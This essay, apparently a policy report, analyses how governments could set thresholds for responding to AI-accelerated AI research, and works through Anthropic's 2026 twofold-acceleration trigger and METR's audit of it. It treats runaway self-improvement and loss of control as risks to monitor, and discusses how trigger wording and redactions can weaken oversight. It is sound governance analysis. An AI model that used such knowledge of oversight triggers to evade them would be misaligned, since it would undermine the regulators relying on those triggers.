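A government that has paid for an audit may feel obliged to act on the results, and after several audits a hold could seem like a small step. Officials might also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an official starts with a probability of 1%, and a company's noisy report of an acceleration factor of 2.1 raises it to 2.5%. If the auditors merely repeat the company's figures and the official treats their findings as independent, the official's estimate rises to 6.2%, enough for a hold that the evidence doesn't justify.

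The best protection is to require new evidence for each step, and to require approval for the hold from people who did not order the audit. The tiers should also expire by default. If officials must justify renewing a hold, it is less likely to continue out of habit, and a regulator has less room for the misuse that the Institute for Progress warns about.

Officials can also develop the opposite habit of repeatedly ordering audits to put off an unpopular decision. Limiting the number of audits before a decision would help, as would estimating the harm from each delay.

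### The burden on smaller companies

Exempting small developers would spare startups most of the burden, but the government has to decide which developers count as small. Kraprayoon and colleagues would require reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they expected most early reports to come from five to ten companies. METR also recommends thresholds that leave out routine work and the vast majority of domestic innovation.

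A fixed exemption becomes outdated as methods improve. The Institute for Progress says that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations now would need only 10^25 a year later. Kraprayoon and colleagues would let the government lower the threshold to 10^25 if necessary, but that would offset only a year of such progress. Basing the exemption on a company's total spending on AI research might work better, because large-scale automated research requires paying for a lot of computing power however efficient the methods are.

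### The risk of leaking secrets

The earlier estimate of $12 million for auditing five companies left out the risk of leaks. If the audits add a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking methods worth $20 billion, the expected cost is $32 million, still below the $50 million in the example. A 1 in 100 chance would raise it to $212 million, and the audit would then need a higher threshold.

Leaving the most valuable secrets out of written reports reduces the risk. Kraprayoon and colleagues would exclude a model's architecture, its training data and the techniques used to train it. But with automated research, officials may need to know about new techniques to work out why progress has sped up. Auditors could examine those details inside the company and report only their conclusions. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), based on work with 39 experts, including some from frontier companies,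 sets out the risks of different types of access and suggests ways to reduce them.

Publishing only industry averages, as Chan and colleagues suggest for some measures, also protects individual companies. But an average can hide the acceleration that the trigger is meant to detect. If one of five companies has doubled its pace and the other four have not changed, the average acceleration factor is 1.2, which is below the running example's threshold of 1.24. The government therefore needs each company's own figure, even if it publishes only the average.

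## How a stated risk tolerance moves the threshold

The thresholds so far come from minimizing expected loss, which requires judging how bad a missed warning is compared with a false alarm. Politicians and regulators more often state a risk tolerance, such as "no more than a 1% chance of missing a dangerous acceleration", which can set a threshold without that judgment.

### A ceiling on missed warnings

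In the running example, the prior probability of the fast state is 0.2. To keep the overall chance of a missed warning at 1%, the trigger can miss at most 5% of fast states, because 20% × 5% is 1%. In the fast state, 5% of readings fall below 1.34, so that is the threshold, and the 20% of steady readings that exceed it cause false alarms. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the trigger can miss only 0.5% of fast states. The threshold then falls to 0.97, and 53% of steady readings cause false alarms.

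These ceilings imply loss ratios of about 11 and 110. An official who accepts either ceiling but also says that a missed warning is 20 times as bad as a false alarm is being inconsistent, because the best threshold for a ratio of 20 is 1.24. Raising the threshold from 1.24 to 1.34 avoids about 15 false alarms for each extra missed warning, which is fewer than the 20 needed to justify the change. Lowering it from 1.24 to 0.97 causes about 43 extra false alarms for each missed warning it prevents, which is more than the 20 the official would accept.

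One way to use both statements is to treat the ceiling as a hard limit and minimize expected loss within it. The 1% ceiling permits any threshold up to 1.34, so the official can keep 1.24. The 0.1% ceiling requires lowering the threshold to 0.97, which adds 0.11F to the expected loss of each decision, or about $550 million if a mistaken hold costs $5 billion. Supporters of the 0.1% ceiling should be willing to justify that added loss.

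The prior also affects the threshold more under a ceiling than under the expected-loss rule. If the prior is 0.02 instead of 0.2, a trigger can miss half of all fast states and still meet the 1% ceiling, so the threshold rises from 1.34 to 2.0. The expected-loss rule would raise it by only 0.40. With a prior below 1%, a government could meet the ceiling by never responding. A company that wanted a lenient trigger would therefore gain a lot by arguing for a low prior.

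It also matters what the ceiling limits. Suppose it applies to disasters instead of missed warnings, and that a 90-day hold lowers the chance of a disaster in the fast state from 5% to 4%, as in the earlier example. The overall chance of disaster is then 1% if the government never responds and 0.8% if it always does. Every threshold therefore meets a 1% tolerance, but a government that wants 0.5% needs a stronger response, since no threshold can achieve it.

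A tolerance also needs a period and a scope. A 1% chance per quarter adds up to about 33% over ten years. If the 1% covers five companies that could each accelerate separately, each company's share is about 0.2%, which lowers the threshold to 1.07 and raises false alarms to 43%.

### Fixing one error rate

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a method that needs neither a prior nor a number for how bad each error is. The user sets a maximum for one error rate and then makes the other as low as possible. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best way to do this is to respond whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds some cut-off. In the running example, that means responding whenever the reading exceeds a threshold.

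The threshold depends heavily on which error the user limits. Limiting false alarms to 5%, the scientific convention, gives a threshold of 1.66, which misses 20% of fast states. Limiting missed warnings to 5% lowers the threshold to 1.34 and raises the false alarm rate to 20%.

The method also makes poor use of a better indicator. Suppose the standard deviation falls from 0.4 to 0.2. With missed warnings still fixed at 5%, the threshold rises to 1.67 and false alarms almost disappear. But a threshold of 1.44 would cut missed warnings to 0.2% while causing false alarms in only 1.5% of steady readings. At a loss ratio of 20, the expected loss at 1.67 is more than nine times the expected loss at 1.44.

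### Deciding when nobody trusts the prior

In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed another rule, now called minimax regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action in the same state, so F and M are both regrets. Under this rule, the official chooses the threshold that minimizes the larger of the two states' average regrets.

In the running example, the average regret is the false-alarm rate times F in the steady state and the missed-warning rate times 20F in the fast state. Raising the threshold lowers the first and increases the second, so the best compromise is where they are equal, at a threshold of 1.16. At that threshold, the trigger gives false alarms in 35% of steady readings and misses 1.7% of fast states.

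An official with a prior of 0.30 would choose the same threshold. Minimax regret therefore behaves like a fixed prior and would give 1.16 even if everyone agreed that the chance of the fast state was one in a million.

Minimax regret can also change its recommendation when someone adds an option that nobody wants. Suppose a short hold loses $3 billion in the steady state and $8 billion in the fast state, while a long hold loses $7 billion and $2 billion. The largest regret is $6 billion for the short hold and $4 billion for the long one, so the rule favors the long hold. Suppose doing nothing is then added as an option, and it loses nothing in the steady state and $20 billion in the fast state. The long hold's largest regret rises to $7 billion, because doing nothing would have been better in the steady state. The short hold's largest regret is still $6 billion, so the rule now favors the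 short hold.

Some officials may have a range of priors in mind and dislike not knowing which is right. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of colored balls than on one with an unknown mix, even when they have no reason to expect worse odds from the second. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this attitude into a rule for choosing the action with the best result under the least favorable probability in the range. The fast state is more harmful, so the least favorable probability here is the highest prior. A range from 0.02 to 0.2 gives the same threshold as before, 1.24, and extending the range to 0.5 lowers it to 1.02.

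The rule's weakness is that the most pessimistic adviser the official takes seriously sets the threshold. The rule can also support the opposite action if the response has unknown dangers of its own, such as a permanent loss of technological leadership.

| Rule (illustrative, prior 0.2 and loss ratio 20 where needed) | Threshold | False alarms | Missed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms limited to 5% | 1.66 | 5% | 20% |
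| 1% overall chance of a missed warning | 1.34 | 20% | 5% |
| Lowest expected loss | 1.24 | 27% | 2.9% |
| Minimax regret | 1.16 | 35% | 1.7% |
| Highest prior in a range up to 0.5 | 1.02 | 48% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% overall chance of a missed warning | 0.97 | 53% | 0.5% |

### The standard of proof as a hidden tolerance

Many policies give no number for risk but still set a tolerance by stating how sure someone must be before acting. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, which is the right standard only if a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad. "Cannot be ruled out" calls for action at a much lower probability, but how much lower depends on what probability is low enough to rule the danger out.

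| Standard (illustrative, prior 0.2) | Respond above this probability | Implied loss ratio | Threshold | False alarms | Missed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt, taken as 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 2.19 | 0.1% | 69% |
| More likely than not | 50% | 1 | 1.72 | 3.6% | 24% |
| Cannot be ruled out, taken as 5% | 5% | 19 | 1.25 | 27% | 3.0% |
| Cannot be ruled out, taken as 1% | 1% | 99 | 0.99 | 51% | 0.6% |
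| Cannot be ruled out, taken as 0.1% | 0.1% | 999 | 0.62 | 83% | 0.03% |

Anthropic used the "cannot be ruled out" standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards that it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for earlier models, but it had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards.

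Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trial of help with biological weapons, the model raised participants' scores 1.82-fold, just short of the twofold increase set in advance as a signal. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the true figure could easily have been above two. Under a "more likely than not" standard, Anthropic might have released the model without the new safeguards. OpenAI also took a precautionary approach in August 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" level for biology.

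The low standard suited the response because Anthropic could keep selling the model. A false alarm meant using some computing power, doing extra security work and wrongly blocking some requests. The same standard would be much harder to defend if the response took the model off the market. The standard can also become permanent, because nobody can prove that a danger is absent, and better models make it harder to rule out. In the last row of the table, five out of six steady readings fail to rule out the fast state.

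An evaluator can make the same choice implicitly by choosing a statistical test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to test whether a model is below a limit. The evaluator can require either the average measurement or the upper end of the confidence interval to be below it. If the limit is an acceleration factor of 2, the first test gives a threshold of 2.0 in the running example and misses half of all fast states. The second, with a 95% interval, gives a threshold of 1.22 and misses 2.5%. The paper recommends collecting more data when the interval overlaps the limit, which makes sense if the delay does little harm.

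The word "expect" is ambiguous too. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance that progress will become four times as fast and an 80% chance that it will become 1.5 times as fast. The average is 2, so the company could say it expects a doubling, even though it thinks a doubling is unlikely. A rule that relies on forecasts should state whether it means the average or a particular probability.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

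Other industries have used numerical tolerances for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, collects several:

- In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.
- In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.
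- For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

When a risk falls between the two UK limits, operators must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule resembles minimizing expected loss below a hard ceiling, but it puts extra weight on safety. Critics say the principle is vague and can discourage innovation.

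Koessler and colleagues found three main ways that regulators choose a numerical risk tolerance. Some look at the risks people already take, for example by driving. Most seem to copy other industries. A few, notably in shipping, weigh costs and benefits systematically. Shipping regulators used airline revenue to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for a given risk of death. Revenue would be a poor measure of benefit for AI, since it leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

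Limits designed for plant accidents can't sensibly be copied for global disasters. The Dutch limit on the yearly probability of a nuclear accident falls with the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths to 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extending the formula to 10 million deaths gives 1 in 100 quadrillion, which is too low for anyone to demonstrate.

The failure limits that engineers set for safety equipment are a closer comparison for a warning trigger. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces a scale of four Safety Integrity Levels, based on how often a safety system fails when needed. The lowest level allows failure 1% to 10% of the time, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. The running example's trigger, which misses 2.9% of fast states, would reach only the lowest level. To reach the highest, its threshold would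 have to fall to 0.51, and 89% of steady readings would then cause false alarms. Engineers can usually reach the higher levels by improving the equipment or adding backups, but a government with a noisy indicator can do so only by responding almost all the time.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for decisions to rest on a numerical limit alone. They recommend using such limits to help choose capability thresholds, which evaluators can test more easily. They also point out that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The advantage of stating a limit in advance is that a company can't decide after seeing the results that the risk was acceptable.

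### What AI laws and company frameworks leave out

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a catastrophe only by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI uses a similar definition, with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. None of these definitions sets a probability above which such an event becomes unacceptable. A risk tolerance needs both a size and a probability, because a one-in-ten chance of 50 deaths is a much greater risk than a one-in-a-billion chance of the same harm.

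Jackson and colleagues found that company thresholds for cyberattacks also generally lack explicit probabilities and rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 7% for setting a risk tolerance and advised it to state the maximum risk it would accept, preferably as a probability and a severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists tying such limits to actual harms as an unsolved problem.

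### Deliberately conservative thresholds

If nobody can estimate the risk well, a government can set the threshold lower than the best estimate suggests. Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, set where the increase in risk is substantial but not yet severe. For automated research, they propose setting the limit at a model that substantially accelerates AI research and development. They suggest that regulators later express this limit as a percentage acceleration with a corresponding percentage increase in the chance of losing control, but they leave both percentages blank.

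They also warn against treating any detectable increase in danger as intolerable, because that would give companies a reason to measure less carefully. Small increases should instead lead to further investigation, as they do in the lower tiers of a tiered trigger.

"Conservative" can also describe a threshold that fires late. Anterola and colleagues use the word this way for their fivefold threshold, which they think every company should be willing to accept as a minimum because it fires late. A government that misread the word and adopted this threshold out of caution would get its warning late.

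Safety margins can also add up unnoticed. Suppose one analyst raises the prior in the running example from 0.2 to 0.5 to be safe, a second doubles the loss ratio to 40, and a third subtracts 0.2 from the resulting threshold. The threshold falls to 0.71, and 77% of steady readings cause false alarms. Under the original prior, that threshold would be right only if a missed warning were about 560 times as bad as a false alarm, which none of the three analysts believes. It is better to use best estimates throughout and add one explicit margin at the end.

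### What risk the public accepts

In a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher (University of Queensland, 2026, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*).

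That comparison depends heavily on the choice of standard. Flying causes about 150 deaths a year, so 4,000 times as many would be 600,000. That is an average yearly risk of about 7 in 100,000 per person worldwide, just below the level that the UK nuclear industry treats as unacceptable. Regulators would be much stricter if the deaths might all come from one event, as they could with AI. The survey question also didn't mention any tradeoffs, and most people would probably ask for airline-level safety if they had to give up nothing for it.

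American polls show a similar mood. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a poll that Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes, respondents had little confidence in either political party to manage the technology. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

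One question did include a tradeoff. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so these figures deserve some caution. If they are right, support for safety is much weaker when it means falling behind other countries. None of these polls gives a loss ratio. A more useful survey would ask people how many unnecessary 90-day holds they would accept to avoid missing one real acceleration.

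### Who should set the tolerance

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object that AI developers and AI safety organizations have taken over the public's decision about which risks to accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now do both, using talk of an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify looser standards than those for nuclear power. Their main concern is military uses of AI, but the objection applies directly to a company that sets its own threshold for automated research.

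*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published the year before, offers a partial reply. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. But a company accepts some level of risk whenever it trains or releases a model, even if it never states what that level is. Until a regulator sets a limit, a published company tolerance at least gives outsiders something to criticize. Borrowing limits from older industries would not be enough, because regulators have no record of failures they could use to check whether automated research meets them.

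The two arguments that Khlaaf and Myers West criticize also don't always favor looser standards. Fear of losing to China raises the threshold by giving more weight to the harm from a false alarm, while fear of an existential disaster lowers it by giving more weight to the harm from a missed warning. Their point about who decides is stronger, because a company could emphasize whichever fear suits it.

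Even an honest company would choose the wrong threshold for society, because it bears different losses. Suppose that, in the running example, a company bears 80% of the loss from a false alarm but only 1% of the loss from a missed warning. A loss ratio of 20 for society becomes 0.25 for the company, and the company's best threshold is 1.94, which misses 44% of fast states. Everyone else bears 20% of the loss from a false alarm and 99% of the loss from a missed warning, so their loss ratio is 99. Their best threshold is 0.99, which gives false alarms in half of all steady readings. Letting only the people at risk decide would also set the wrong threshold for society, so whoever sets the tolerance has to count both groups' losses.

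A legislature is the most obvious candidate to set the tolerance, as a maximum yearly chance of a defined harm across all companies combined. A technical agency could then estimate the error rates and calculate the threshold. This would follow Starr's division of labor, and the US nuclear regulator similarly consulted the public when it set its safety goals in 1983. In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the limits for AI. The agency would still have considerable power, because its choice of prior can move the threshold as much as the tolerance does, so it should publish both the prior and the tolerance.

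A national legislature still doesn't represent most of the people at risk. An uncontrolled acceleration in California could harm people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote there and may gain little from the companies' profits. Raman and colleagues note that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one. An international agreement could give those countries a say, but it would take years to negotiate. In the meantime, a government can count foreign deaths and losses at full value when it estimates M, though the people who suffer them have no way to make it do so.

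## How a twofold-acceleration threshold performed in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research three times, said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its work, and in November declared the threshold met. This is the closest any episode has come to a field test of a trigger for AI research. The test is incomplete because the response was mild and nobody yet knows whether progress was in the steady state or the fast state.

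### Three rewrites in five months

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's policy had two levels for automated research. AI would reach the lower one by fully automating entry-level research, and the higher one by dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. It conceded that ruling that level out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

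Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new threshold was AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, and on 2 April Anthropic chose the first meaning. Under that meaning, researcher productivity would have to much more than double before the trigger fired, rising about ninefold in Cotra's model.

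The third rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It addresses the case where research is getting harder and AI only makes up for it. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI restores the old pace, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress has not accelerated. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and progress may well continue at the same pace if the two effects keep cancelling out.

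That is a sound reason if runaway acceleration is the only worry. But AI would produce half the progress of a company in this position, and its staff could be losing their understanding of the research while the pace looked normal.

In both clarifications, Anthropic rejected the reading that would have been easier to meet. The second took effect a week before the date for which Anthropic assessed its models in its next report. There is no evidence that the company was trying to avoid its own trigger, but outsiders can't rule it out.

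### The August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in mid-August and assessed the company's models as of 15 July. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests no longer registered improvements, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The company also had an unreleased model, "Model 2", that seemed more powerful than its best public one. It did not plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

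METR later read the private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

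The running example shows how much the wording could matter. An official who initially assigns a 2% probability to the fast state and has a loss ratio of 20 should respond once that probability rises above 4.8%.

| What the official learns (illustrative) | Probability of the fast state afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only that the reading is below 2 | 1% |
| That the reading is 1.97 | 28% |

The verdict that acceleration is below 2 is mildly reassuring, because almost all steady readings fall below 2 and only half of fast ones do. The estimate behind that verdict is strong evidence of the fast state, so the two lead to opposite decisions. A company should therefore publish its estimate and range of uncertainty along with the verdict, so that officials with other priors and loss ratios can apply their own thresholds.

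According to Zinner, Anthropic defended its verdict by saying it was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speedup, though it believed AI had since been key to sustaining the faster trend. Under the policy, the cause of a speedup also matters, so even a measured twofold acceleration would not have met the threshold by itself. The August report also improved on February's, which METR (2026) had criticized for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

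### What METR examined

On 5 November, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and a separate assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. For the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

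The internal data included the date each model became available to most employees. Brinsa points out that these dates put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, while an outsider who follows public launches may still be looking at the previous generation. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

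The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

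METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and gradable results. It would not have been surprised if the factor had been 1.3 or 3. The team was not unanimous, and the conclusion drew partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

It is less certain how much of this was due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

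Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking much of this, though METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy at Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Helping other laboratories go faster is a real safety concern, but it is a reason not to publish the details, rather than a reason not to show them to a government agency in confidence.

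### Why the estimate fell to 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have inflated the factor. If the earlier rate had been 36% higher, the same recent progress would have given a factor of 1.4.

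Anthropic's policy uses the company's fastest sustained pace without much AI help as its baseline, to avoid setting the baseline too low. METR used the average pace over a fixed period, so a factor of 2.0 by its method would not necessarily meet the policy's threshold.

The policy's other baseline is the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, and METR's estimate falls further short of doubling that. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.18, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. To double the expected pace, Anthropic would have needed progress at about 2.4 times the old rate. The 80% figure is METR's rough guess, but someone could accept all of METR's numbers and still conclude that the threshold had not been met.

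February's wording would have made the threshold much easier to meet. Ho and colleagues found that progress across the industry was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. If Anthropic's progress sped up similarly, its pace in October 2026 was about 3.7 times its pace before April 2024, the period that makes up most of the 2018–2024 baseline. Much of that extra speed came from the reasoning models of 2024 rather than automated research, so the later baselines are more sensible. But the acceleration factor could be anywhere between 1.6 and 3.7 depending on the baseline, so the baseline needs to be fixed in advance, preferably as a number. Anthropic's policy describes its baselines in words, which leaves the company to calculate the number once it has the measurements.

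### Which rules would have fired

If a government had tied a response to a twofold acceleration and received METR's measurement in November, it could have estimated the chance that the true factor was above two by fitting a lognormal curve. This is a bell curve for the logarithm of the factor, and it suits ratios because it treats doubling and halving as equally large changes.

| How the analyst reads METR's numbers | Chance that the factor is above 1.5 | Chance that it is above 2 |
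|---|---|---|
| Centered on 1.9, with the width of the 95% interval | 93% | 37% |
| Centered on 2.05, the interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale | 98% | 56% |
| Centered on 1.9, adding the spread between analyses | 79% | 43% |
| Centered on 1.4, for all developers, with the same width as the first row | 33% | 1% |

On the first reading, the warning does not trigger under a rule that compares the best estimate with two, or under a "more likely than not" rule. It triggers easily under a rule that requires a response unless someone can show that the chance of a doubling is below 5%.

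The second row shows that the choice of curve can determine whether the "more likely than not" rule fires. METR's interval extends further above its estimate of 1.9 than below it, so a simple curve can match either the estimate or both ends of the interval, but not all three numbers. An analyst who matches the ends gets a probability of 56% instead of 37%, and the rule fires. A decision about a 90-day hold should not depend on that choice. The "cannot rule out" rule gives the same answer in the first three rows, and only the choice of whose models to count changes it.

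An official still has to use each reading to estimate the probability of the fast state, because an acceleration factor above two is not the same as being in that state.

| Reading | Probability of the fast state, prior 0.2 (illustrative) | Probability of the fast state, prior 0.02 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.97 (Anthropic's private indicator) | 83% | 28% |
| 1.9 (METR's main analysis) | 75% | 20% |
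| 1.4 (all developers) | 12% | 1.1% |
| 1.1 (the lowest of METR's analyses) | 2% | 0.2% |

With a loss ratio of 20, both officials should respond to the first two readings and neither should respond to the last. They disagree only about the reading of 1.4. The example's standard deviation of 0.4 happens to be close to the 0.33 implied by METR's interval. But that interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of analysis, so these probabilities understate the uncertainty.

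### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic announced its decision in its share-sale documents. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warned investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, Zinner reports, Anthropic added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible.

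On 10 November a second amendment declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on observations of current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the technical documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the amendment was about where the research was heading, not about a single model.

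Anthropic's wording changed from "may imminently" to "met" in eight days, and METR's reports came out in between. The reports may not have changed Anthropic's mind, since the company already had the data and had discussed it with METR for weeks. The amendment did not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or by when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but these were redacted. Without a public number and date, outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast later.

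Acting on a forecast was still reasonable because the planned response was mostly security work and record-keeping, which would do little harm if the forecast was wrong.

### Was August a missed warning?

METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, but most of the relevant researchers there and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner. By November, Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had been crossed, according to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

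Staying silent in August was a missed warning only if research was in the fast state, which nobody has established, and if a warning could have prevented some loss. If the danger from the July models was low, as METR agreed, and the planned measures could start in November without losing much of their value, then the silence did little harm, whether the true acceleration factor was above or below two. In the terms of the running example, M was probably small for that response and that quarter.

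The delay would matter more with a stronger response. Suppose, for illustration, that a government had tied a 90-day hold to this threshold, that M was $100 billion, and that each quarter of delay made a tenth of M unavoidable. Waiting the 118 days from 15 July to 10 November would then have lost about $13 billion if progress was in the fast state.

A stronger argument is that Anthropic misapplied its own rule. The policy covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. The company's central estimate was just below two and newer models were on the way, so one might have expected it to forecast a doubling in August. Anthropic could answer that it thought the estimate was probably too high and that AI's share was unclear. Both answers are reasonable under a best-estimate rule but not enough under the "cannot rule out" standard that Anthropic applied to biological weapons in 2025, because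 the company had written that a factor above two was plausible.

The August verdict was therefore defensible under the policy's wording, but the wording was badly suited to the response. Extra logging and security research have a low F, so their trigger should fire when a doubling is plausible. According to the policy, it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for less demanding versions of the same measures. With such a threshold, Anthropic could have begun the extra logging and security research in August without claiming that the pace of progress had doubled.

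### What a government could have known

A government that relied on public data would have had a much weaker signal. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at released models could make a case for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and no other change in the rate of progress. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely than a one-time jump.

Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn. In September, it put the speedup at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and it gave a figure of about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model. METR's figure of 1.9 included further internal models. An official who followed these documents closely could have seen the trend by October, while one who waited for a clear statement would have learned on 2 November that the threshold was close and on 10 November that Anthropic considered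 it met.

The cumulative method shows what the difference in data does to an alarm. In the running example, a reading of 1.97 adds 2.94 to the total and a reading of 1.9 adds another 2.50. The total of 5.44 is above the alarm height of 4.38, so a detector with Anthropic's internal figures would have fired on the second reading. A reading of 1.4 subtracts 0.63, so a detector that received the all-developer figure every quarter would have stayed near zero indefinitely. (The two internal readings share much of their data, which makes the first alarm less impressive than it looks.)

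Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most of what the public knows about AI's risks comes from the AI companies. An outside estimate of Anthropic's acceleration existed because the company invited METR to examine it. METR's reports contain no comparable examination of another company, so a government that wanted to know whether a rival had accelerated as much would have had only the public data.

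### What followed the declaration

Anthropic did not announce a new safety measure with its declaration. It said it was evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, so an official who watched those pages but not the securities filings would have missed the declaration.

Anthropic had started part of the planned response, its ambitious security research projects, by early April, seven months before the trigger fired. Starting early was sensible for work that takes a long time, but it means the trigger changed less than its place in the policy suggests. The policy's list of responses to this threshold does not include the company's 14-day wait before using new models for research or its six-week delay in pretraining.

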